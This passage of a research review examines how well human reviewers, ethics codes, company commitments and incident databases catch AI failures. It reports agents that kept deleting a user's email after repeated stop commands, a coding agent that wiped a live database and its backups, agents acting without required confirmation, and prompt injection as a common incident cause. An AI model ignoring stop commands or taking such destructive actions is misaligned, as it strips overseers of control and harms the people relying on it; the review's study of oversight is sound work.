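That is about half of the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the team's previous trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the physicians scored about 15 points higher on those.

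These physicians received more than a "nudge". The coloured light was based on three other models, so it gave them a second opinion, and it may have helped by supplying information rather than by making them more careful. The trial also tested the light and the general accuracy figure together, so it can't show whether the figure helped. The physicians in Schlicker's study also saw such a figure, and it may have made them trust a broken system.

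The remedy also depends on the rating models detecting the errors. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, they would mark it with a green light, and a reviewer might check it less carefully than if there were no light.

### Explanations

Explanations can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching errors. In Xu's experiment, lay people saw an AI's answer either alone or with one of several kinds of explanation. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's answer.

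| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation improved overall accuracy only because the AI was right on ten out of twelve images. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it improves overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that its explanations were helping people review the AI.

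Wrong AI suggestions barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and medical students given the same task did defer to the AI more. But the doctors had ranked the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

Explaining how a system works can make people suspicious of it without making them more accurate. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked people recruited online to estimate the number of dots in an image that had far too many to count in the minute allowed. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges and scaled up to the whole image. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were much too low.

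| Help given over 16 rounds | Followed the algorithm | Accuracy of final guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation of how the algorithm worked | Less | No better, possibly worse |
| Correct answer after each round | Less | Better |
| Both | Least | About the same as with no help |

People who read the explanation apparently realised that the algorithm's number was inaccurate but had no better one to replace it. Walter concludes that spotting poor advice and correcting it are separate skills. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), the researchers said flatly that explanation made people's decisions worse. They are now more cautious, because much of the apparent harm disappears when they exclude implausibly low guesses.

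Feedback worked, perhaps because it gave participants a starting point for the next image rather than teaching them to judge the algorithm. Someone who had just learned that an image contained 2,000 dots could work from that number. A radiologist can't use yesterday's diagnosis that way. Feedback is also impossible when nobody learns the right answer, as with most rejected job applicants.

Explanations help reviewers more when they point to something the reviewer can check. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's answer alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations modelled on a dermatologist's. The gain was small, and although 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse. Cases where people refused unsafe requests after seeing a log of earlier steps in the approval prompt fit the same pattern, since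 the log gave them facts to check.

### Training, second reviewers and lighter workloads

Almost everyone, including Gaube and colleagues, recommends training, but there is little evidence about what it adds. Neither of Qazi's trials included untrained physicians for comparison. In the heart-sound experiment, work experience made no difference to the results. The dot experiment suggests that practice cases with the answers revealed might help more than lessons on how an AI works, but nobody has shown this for doctors or programmers.

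A second reviewer is more likely to help if they work independently, unlike Skitka's pairs of students, who shared the monitoring. Xu and colleagues suggest calling in a second reviewer when the AI's answer substantially changes the first reviewer's initial assessment, but they didn't test this.

In the made-up heart-sound example, a similar rule would require a second physician to listen to the 26 of 100 recordings on which the first physician and the AI disagree. Those 26 would include 8 of the AI's 10 errors, and the second physician would have a fair chance of catching them without being told the earlier answers. The rule would miss the other 2 errors because the first physician had made the same mistake as the AI.

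The evidence that lighter workloads help is mostly indirect. Breaks helped Mackworth's radar watchers, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. But cutting the number of approval requests from 18 to 10 in Yan's experiment didn't help people refuse the bad ones. Reviewers would make fewer decisions if they approved whole plans, but it's unknown what share of errors they would catch that way. Offering reviewers more time isn't enough if they don't use it. Recchia and colleagues let some of their freelancers research for longer than 20 minutes and paid them $15 for each correct answer, but few took the extra time.

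### Seeded errors

An organisation can find out whether any of these remedies works for its own reviewers by planting known mistakes among real cases. Airports have long done this with baggage screening. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener has to report it. The software then tells the screener that the threat was a test, whether or not they caught it. The airport can use the results to estimate each screener's catch rate, and screeners get feedback that most reviewers of AI lack.

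The same method works for AI output, as long as someone removes the planted errors that reviewers miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the planted commands never ran. A hospital would likewise have to correct a planted misdiagnosis before it affected the patient.

A test needs enough errors to mean anything. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all n seeded errors is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

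A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 out of 59. So if a reviewer does catch all 59, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%. Testing with 58 errors is not quite enough for that confidence level, because the chance of catching them all rises to 5.1%.

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if the reviewer misses none |
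| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A single miss raises the number of errors needed for the 5% standard from 59 to 93. Even a reviewer who misses only 2% of errors has only about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. Most reviewers in the experiments so far missed far more than 2%, so for them the test is more useful as an estimate of how many errors they miss. If a reviewer catches about half of 59 errors, that estimate has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way.

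If one output in a hundred is a seeded error, a reviewer must check 5,900 outputs to see 59 seeded errors. For someone who answers 200 approval prompts a day, that takes about six working weeks. A team can reach 59 faster by pooling its results, but the team's average may hide one person who approves everything. The errors also have to vary, because 59 versions of the same unsafe database command would show only whether reviewers recognise that command. The organisation should also track false alarms.

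Reviewers who know they are being tested may catch more errors than usual. They expect to find something, they may worry about their record, and the planted errors make errors more common, which makes all errors easier to notice. The mammography specialists, for example, missed far fewer cancers in a test than in ordinary clinical work. An announced one-week test may therefore overstate how well reviewers do the rest of the year. Planting errors permanently and at unpredictable times may keep reviewers alert and help them catch real errors, provided that they can't tell the two apart.

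### Where the evidence is

The remedies with the best results come from a few tasks, and hardly any have been tried on more than one.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to look for a particular kind of flaw | Code review | Large gain |
| Relevant facts in the approval prompt | AI agents' actions | Fewer unsafe approvals, more refusals of safe requests |
| Ratings that flag doubtful answers | Written medical cases | Moderate gain in one trial |
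| Correct answers after each decision | Estimating dots | Better guesses |
| Arguments for both answers | Law, medicine and Lojban questions | Possible gain when the AI is wrong |
| Answering first | Skin images, heart sounds, written medical cases | Sometimes less deference, no gain in final accuracy |
| Explanations | Skin images, estimating dots | Mixed, and harmful for lay people when the AI is wrong |
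| Training in how AI goes wrong | No comparison with untrained reviewers | Recommended |
| An independent second reviewer for disagreements | Not tested | Recommended |
| Fewer decisions per reviewer | AI agents' actions | No gain in one small experiment |

A software company can act on the top two rows now. An employer worried about discrimination has much less evidence to guide it, because none of the remedies that worked were tested on biased recommendations.

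## Whether ethical guidelines change what developers and companies do

The evidence for ethical guidelines is even weaker than the evidence for the remedies for reviewers. The best-known experiment found no sign that a code of ethics changes developers' decisions, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect. Companies have kept some voluntary commitments better than others, and their commitment to protect their models from theft is among those they have kept least well.

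### An experiment with the ACM code

Hagendorff relied heavily on one experiment when he concluded that guidelines rarely affect decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on "strong ethical standards".

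Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. The researchers based most of them on questions programmers had posted online, about issues such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Two resembled famous scandals. In one, the developer could write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen's engineers did to make diesel cars look cleaner than they were. In the other, the developer could copy the company's data to a personal drive to work at home, much like the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code from Waymo.

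The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The table shows the results for the two dilemmas based on scandals.

| Who would do it | Shown the ACM code | Not shown the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who would write test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals who would write it | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
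| Students who would copy the data | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Professionals who would copy the data | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

About four in ten professionals would write the test-evading software, with or without the code of ethics. Copying the data is more relevant to security, but so few people were willing to do it that the code could not have reduced the number by much.

The comparison group had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. It can't show how either group would have behaved at a company that never mentioned ethics.

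### What so small an experiment can miss

Suppose that half of the people without a code would choose the worse action. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

2.8 × √(0.5 / n).

| People in each group | Smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 28 percentage points |
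| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

McNamara's professionals were in groups of 49 and 56, so the first row applies to them. The students' groups were smaller, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more among them. Testing 11 dilemmas at once also requires stronger evidence on each one to avoid false positives. If the code had affected only one dilemma, it would have needed to shift the professionals' answers by about 36 points for the study to detect it reliably.

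Few people would expect a page of principles to have that large an effect. The code might more realistically lower the share of developers willing to write the test-evading software from 40% to 30%. That would deter one in four of those who would otherwise be willing, at almost no cost, but an experiment with 50 people per group would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

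For the professionals' answers on that dilemma, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 percentage points fewer people writing the software after seeing the code of ethics to 24 points more. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results. Their experiment is good evidence against a dramatic effect but provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

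The study also measured what people said they would do, without a deadline or a manager asking for the feature. Those pressures would probably make a code of ethics less effective in a real job, though an employer can remind staff of its code and discipline people who break it.

Many developers do not know that the ACM has a code of ethics, so they cannot choose to apply it. Only 39 of the 105 professionals both knew of the ACM and knew that it had a code, and the share of students was about the same. Yet 100 of the professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important to an organisation's success.

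None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 who would. The researchers suggest that developers may choose better if they can see how a decision resembles a well-known case. This fits Mittelstadt's point that medicine's specific rules came out of scandals. But the study didn't randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Students who had just agreed to write the software also had a reason not to mention the scandal.

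### Codes in other jobs

Research on other occupations is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. Most of these studies also used hypothetical decisions. One of the two studies that found no significant effect, by Cleek and Leonard, tested business students and was the model for the ACM experiment.

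Harrington's 1996 study of employees who work with information systems is the closest to security. According to McNamara and colleagues, Harrington found that codes of conduct did little to prevent computer misuse such as breaking into systems, writing viruses and sabotaging a competitor's security. Employees' tendency to deny responsibility for what they did mattered more.

That result is about people who attack systems on purpose. A developer who leaves an unsafe search box on a website usually means no harm and may not have thought about attackers. A code of ethics might remind that developer to consider them, even if it can't deter a saboteur.

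### Making developers feel accountable

If denying responsibility leads to misuse, making developers feel responsible might prevent it. In *Elevating Developers' Accountability Awareness in AI Systems Development*, Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised online experiment to test which arguments make developers feel responsible. Some developers read that they were accountable for the process of building a system, and others that they were accountable for the outcome, meaning what the system goes on to do.

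The process argument made developers feel more accountable, plausibly because they control how they work but have much less say over how customers use the product. The outcome argument worked about as well once the researchers backed both arguments with evidence.

This suggests that guidelines are better worded as specific tasks, such as "check every input that a visitor can type", so that developers know what they will have to answer for. Under a guideline like "prevent harm to users", they have to answer for events they may never hear about. However, Schmidt and colleagues measured how accountable developers felt, and a developer can feel accountable and still release the unsafe search box.

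### What developers say they do

Survey results are much more positive than those of the ACM experiment. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of the 307 who had experience developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with the principle of data protection and privacy, and 88% with accountability. About 68% said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did.

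There are good reasons to doubt that two thirds of AI developers are so conscientious. People who answer a survey about ethics may care about it more than their colleagues, and few respondents like to admit that they ignore it. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, which the researchers didn't test. A person can feel "somewhat familiar" with privacy without having read a guideline, and the professionals who didn't know about the ACM code probably would too.

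Europeans rated themselves less familiar with most principles than people elsewhere did, even though they have the EU's ethics guidelines and the AI Act. They may know less, or they may have a stricter idea of what being familiar means, so these ratings may be a poor measure of knowledge.

People who said they knew the principles well also said they used them more often. On five-point scales, each extra point of familiarity was associated with a frequency of use about 0.3 points higher, after controlling for experience and knowledge of laws and official frameworks. Reading guidelines may encourage developers to apply them, but developers who already care about ethics are also more likely to read guidelines.

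Security specialists reported the least familiarity with most of the principles, apart from privacy and the prevention of harm. This finding is weak, because the survey included only 13 security specialists who had developed AI and the differences between job types weren't statistically significant. Their unfamiliarity may not matter much for security, because they said they concentrated on measures such as encryption and access control, which protect data whether or not the person installing them knows the principles.

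The survey also asked managers what their companies did.

| Action | Share of 60 managers who reported it |
| --- | --- |
| Ethics training for employees | 60% |
| Ethics guidelines for developing and using AI | 60% |
| An AI ethics committee | 55% |
| Regular audits of AI systems for compliance with ethics | 52% |

Barely half of the managers reported audits, the item most likely to reveal whether a system treats groups differently. That figure may be too high, because the question didn't define what counts as an audit. Baldwin and colleagues also didn't ask what the audits found or whether anybody changed a system as a result.

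Requirements analysts, who turn principles into written requirements for what a product has to do, had mixed views on ethics requirements. Of 34 analysts, 59% said these requirements improved their projects and 29% said they got in the way. One manager said his company builds what the client asks for and can't control how the client uses it.

Earlier surveys were less encouraging. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, cite several in which practitioners cared about ethics, or thought guidelines useful, but didn't take ethics into account in their work. Good answers are also hard to get. The three researchers emailed 40 self-driving car companies about a practical ethics tool and received nine responses. Those who commented wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples.

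### Principles written for AI agents

Developers now write precise instructions of this kind for AI agents. Many software projects contain configuration files that tell an agent how to behave while working on the project. These files are better evidence than a survey because they show what developers actually wrote.

In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects. They used two AI models to look for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They found at least one such statement in 39% of the files and 62% of the projects.

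| Principle | Share of files | Typical instruction to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting or publishing anything |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain the changes and report failures honestly |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and keys out of code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid actions that nobody can undo |
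| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the software accessible and easy to translate |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people reject or reverse the agent's decisions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Preserve the user's own intentions and style |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Avoid burdening volunteers with too many changes |

The security instructions are often specific. In some, developers instruct the agent to treat text from outside the project as material to examine and never as orders, to defend against prompt injection. One settings file blocks a command that discards unsaved work, with a note that such commands had destroyed people's work several times. Developers seem to have written that rule in response to accidents like Alexey Grigorev's rather than to a published principle.

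Gao and colleagues looked for instructions that match a principle, whatever the developer's reason for writing them, which makes it hard to credit guidelines for those instructions. Sensible programmers kept passwords out of shared code long before anyone published principles for AI, and most would presumably still do so without them.

The files rarely mention bias. When the researchers read 93 files that the models had matched to fairness, none mentioned discrimination, although Australia's definition of fairness includes it. The files covered topics such as translation and screen readers for blind users. Much of this software probably makes no decisions about people, so the omission isn't always a failing. But a developer who asks an agent to build a tool for ranking job applicants would get little help from files like these.

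The accountability instructions also rely heavily on human approval, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Of the 95 accountability files that the researchers read closely, 60% required a person to approve the agent's actions, and only 16% called for a person to review the finished work.

Gao and colleagues didn't test whether agents obey the files. Yang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because the agents they tested kept to the user's limits once the request stated them exactly. But those were clear rules about the task in hand, and an agent may treat a general rule in a long file differently. An attacker's hidden instructions can also compete with the file, because the agent reads both as text.

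Software can enforce some rules without relying on the agent to follow them. A permission setting can stop the agent from opening the file that holds a project's passwords, and a small program called a hook can scan every change for passwords before the agent saves it to the shared project. Settings, hooks and similar files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements. The true share of enforced rules is probably higher, because the AI models may have missed rules written as code. Still, most developers who write down a rule seem to ask the agent to follow it without using software to enforce it.

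### What companies did with their promises to the White House

An individual developer can do little if the company has other priorities, so companies' promises may matter more. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

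*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing, with good reason, since a detailed description of its defences would help attackers. The scores therefore measure openness better than they measure security. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise, the promise puts little pressure on it.

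High scores are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without the commitments. To find out what the commitments changed, researchers would need to compare companies' behaviour before and after they signed, ideally alongside similar companies that didn't sign. There are so few large AI companies that this comparison would never be very precise.

### A law that few employers visibly followed

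New York City has tried to make bias testing compulsory. Since July 2023, employers there may not use software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. Unlike an ethical guideline, this law carries fines, but there has been little enforcement.

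Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others could say that their software didn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Employers make that judgement themselves, and nobody outside the company can easily check it. This gives an employer with a bad audit result a reason to decide that the law didn't require the audit.

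The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

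Two complaints are about what one should expect, since few rejected applicants know that the employer should have published an audit.

Even full compliance wouldn't guarantee fair hiring. The auditor has to calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and race, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for the results. An employer could publish a report showing that the software selected women at half the rate of men and keep using it, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. Publication may embarrass some employers into fixing their software, but so few have published anything that this is hard to test.

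### Auditors and deadlines in the 2026 accord

AI companies' newest promises to the White House are meant to make it easier to check whether the companies keep them. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and the accord is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

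Outside auditors could solve the difficulty that Wang and colleagues ran into. An auditor can inspect how a company protects its weights and report whether the protection is adequate without publishing details that would help a thief. Deadlines also make it easier to tell when a company has failed. The 2023 commitments mostly described what companies would do without setting a date, so it was hard to say that a company had broken them. On 1 January 2027, anyone will be able to ask whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor.

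However, hiring an auditor does not make a company secure. The companies choose the auditors, who may want to be hired again. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards, so the first auditors may start work without agreed standards to apply.

What those standards require will matter a great deal. A standard could require a company to have a written policy on who may access its weights, which an auditor could confirm by reading the policy. Or it could require the company to let hired attackers try to steal the weights, and to fix any weaknesses they exploit. A company could get a favourable audit report under either standard, but only the second requires anyone to test its defences.

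### From a principle to a test

A software team also has to choose between a general principle and a testable requirement. Under ACM's code of ethics, members should build secure systems. A testable requirement on the same subject might forbid the team from inserting a website visitor's text directly into a database command.

| | Ethical principle | Testable requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it asks for | A secure system | No visitor's text in a database command |
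| Who works out what that means | Every developer, each time | Whoever writes the requirement, once |
| How the team checks | People discuss it | Software scans every change |
| What happens after a breach | It depends on the manager | The software can block the release |
| What it leaves out | Instructions for any particular flaw | Every flaw it doesn't mention |

The last row is the best reason to keep the principle. A team that follows only its list of requirements would stop the unsafe database command but might never think about negative holiday requests. Someone has to care about security in general to keep adding to the list.

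Braz and colleagues found that a specific instruction to look for security problems had a large effect on code reviewers. The reviewers hadn't noticed the flaws, and the instruction directed their attention. In McNamara's experiment on the ACM code, however, participants could see that the software would cheat a test, and many chose to write it anyway. An instruction can make people notice what they overlooked much more easily than it can change what they are willing to do. Since most vulnerabilities are probably oversights, this is fairly encouraging for security guidelines that are specific and arrive at the right moment.

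Such a requirement is harder to write for bias, because somebody first has to choose a measure of fairness. And a hiring tool that passes a test comparing selection rates for women and men can still treat older or disabled applicants badly.

### The missing study

None of this research shows that ethical guidelines reduce security failures. The experiments measured intentions and feelings, the surveys measured what people say about themselves, and the studies of companies examined published documents. None of them compared security failures between teams that had a guideline and similar teams that didn't.

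One reason may be that serious failures are rare. If a guideline reduces failures by a fraction r, the number that researchers should expect to see in the group without the guideline, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, is roughly

7.84 × (2 − r) / r².

Detecting a 20% reduction would require about 350 failures. If each company has one serious failure every five years, researchers would have to follow almost 1,800 companies in each group for a year. They would need even more because attackers target some companies more often than others.

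Counting vulnerabilities would be much more practical. If a team's code normally gains ten detectable vulnerabilities a year, 35 teams in each group would produce the same 350. A large software company could run this study alone by giving a new guideline to half of its teams a year before the others and scanning all teams' code the same way.

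## What incident records show

Public records of AI incidents can show how human review failed or worked in a particular case. Researchers can't use them to measure how much review reduces failures, because the records rarely document whether anyone was reviewing the system and seldom include the failures that reviewers prevented.

### How a failure gets into a database

Researchers mostly use three public databases. One of them, the AI Incident Database, collects incidents in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. Volunteers send in news articles and other documents, and human editors decide what to include. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions.

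The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor lists 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Language models identify both from news reports. If two articles about the same event appear more than four days apart, the monitor may count them as two events.

The third database is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. It also covers wider issues such as misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

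Incident counts can vary widely between databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

Most failures probably never reach any incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps a failure must pass to be included in one. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining failures passed each step, fewer than 2% would be included.

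Incident databases are especially poor at capturing discrimination, because a chatbot that shocks an American customer is much more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes. The databases have a different problem with security failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect much fuller records of their own incidents but have little incentive to share them.

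The databases are also a poor source on human review. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents and found that reports rarely documented approval requirements consistently enough to compare them. The OECD monitor's page on a recent attack, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), lists the industry, people affected, type of harm and the system's task, but has no field for a reviewer.

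Adding a "reviewer present" box to incident records would help only a little, because it would be ticked even for a hiring manager who just glances at applications marked red before rejecting them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but do little in practice.

### How often analysts blame oversight

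Several researchers have nevertheless coded incidents for some form of failed oversight. Their estimates range from 3% to 69%.

| Analysis | Incidents | What counted as failed oversight | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 | Human supervision was the primary failure | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 6% |
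| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 199 | An agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limits a human process would require | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 22% |
| Perez | 1,213 | Somebody could have stopped the system but didn't | 28% |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 | Human supervision was the primary failure or contributed to it | 69% |

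The lowest and highest figures come from the same 62 incidents. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) assigned each incident to the first layer of safeguards that could have stopped it, starting with controls on the agent. If tighter permissions would have stopped an agent from deleting a database, they treated the permissions as the primary failure, even if a person had also approved the deletion. The rule is reasonable, but it makes failures of human supervision look almost irrelevant as a primary cause.

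*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) also assigned one root cause to each incident. Prompt injection was the most common, at 82 of the 199 incidents. A reviewer might have caught some of those attacks, but the coding doesn't show how many.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined what had stopped, or could have stopped, the system in each of 1,213 incidents. Nothing stopped it in 972 of them, and in 340 of those 972, a means of stopping it was available but not used. The means could be a court's or regulator's legal power, so these aren't all failures by reviewers. Two language models did the first round of coding, and their answers on whether a stop was feasible matched only about 60% of the time. The label "stopped" is also hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal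 of its security robots after one hit a child.

The individual incidents are more informative than the percentages. Wang and colleagues describe a director of alignment at Meta who watched an agent delete her email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. She had noticed the error but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because her commands didn't halt the agent. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for almost anyone monitoring it to intervene.

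### Why counting can't settle the question

Suppose 900 of 1,000 similar AI systems have a human reviewer, and having one cuts a system's chance of failing from 10% to 5%. The 900 systems with a reviewer then have 45 failures, and the 100 without one have 10. About 82% of the failures (45 of 55) happen with a reviewer present, even though review halves the chance of failure.

If q is the share of systems with a reviewer and k is their failure rate divided by that of systems without one, then

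share of failures with a reviewer present = qk / (qk + 1 − q).

Suppose a perfect database showed that 82% of failures occurred in systems with a human reviewer. We could use this figure to judge how well review works only if we also knew how common reviewers are overall.

| Share of all systems with a reviewer | What the 82% would imply |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | Reviewers halve the failure rate |
| 82% | Reviewers make no difference |
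| 70% | Systems with reviewers fail almost twice as often |

Incident databases leave out systems that didn't fail, so they can't show how common human review is among all deployed systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. That figure is at best a rough guide to how common human review is, because evaluating a system's work isn't the same as approving each action.

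Comparing the failure rates of systems with and without human review could make review look harmful even when it helps, because organisations have good reason to put reviewers on their most dangerous systems. If, without review, those systems would fail three times as often as others, and reviewers halve their failures, they still fail one and a half times as often.

Incident records can also understate how often reviewers prevent failures. For example, reviewers might stop 900 of 1,000 dangerous outputs. If one in ten of the 100 failures reaches a database, but only one in a thousand of the catches does, the database will contain about ten failures and one catch. The reviewers' catch rate would be 90%, but it would look like 9%. Perez acknowledges that a stop that quietly averts harm is less likely to be reported. Companies sometimes publish such cases, as Anthropic did with three actions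 that its automatic check blocked, but they choose which ones to publish.

Some collections include many events that did no harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and only 81 of them involved actual harm. But an event can end harmlessly because of a reviewer, a technical barrier or luck, so these records don't show how often reviewers catch failures either.

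Individual cases can at least show what a reviewer saw, what they could have done and what they did, as well as what stopped the harm or let it spread.

### Arrests after facial recognition matches

According to an American Civil Liberties Union page that Mengesha and colleagues cite, police reliance on facial recognition has led to more than a dozen wrongful arrests. In the Detroit case that Green describes, police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop.

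Software matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to Williams's driving licence photograph. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor hadn't seen the theft, only the video. The police could have looked for evidence of where Williams had been that day, but they arrested him and held him for about 30 hours.

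The software, detectives and witness that appeared to confirm the match all relied on the same poor video. The software had searched a huge collection of photographs for a face resembling the one in the image, so even an innocent person it picked was likely to look convincing. When errors are correlated in this way, a second check adds less evidence than it seems to.

The officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury also relied on comparing images, which couldn't establish where he had been. Angela Lipps spent five months in custody, which shows how long such a mistake can last once people have accepted it.

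Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams now requires police to have evidence beyond a facial recognition result, or a line-up that follows directly from one, before they arrest someone.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the human reviewer and could brake or steer at any time.

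The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it.

Uber's engineers had relied heavily on the driver. They had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency because they worried about false alarms. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while the self-driving system was in control. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the in-car videos that could have shown drivers looking away.

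This case gives limited support to the critics' argument about false assurance, because Uber also had a technical reason to switch off the factory system: its radar could interfere with Uber's own.

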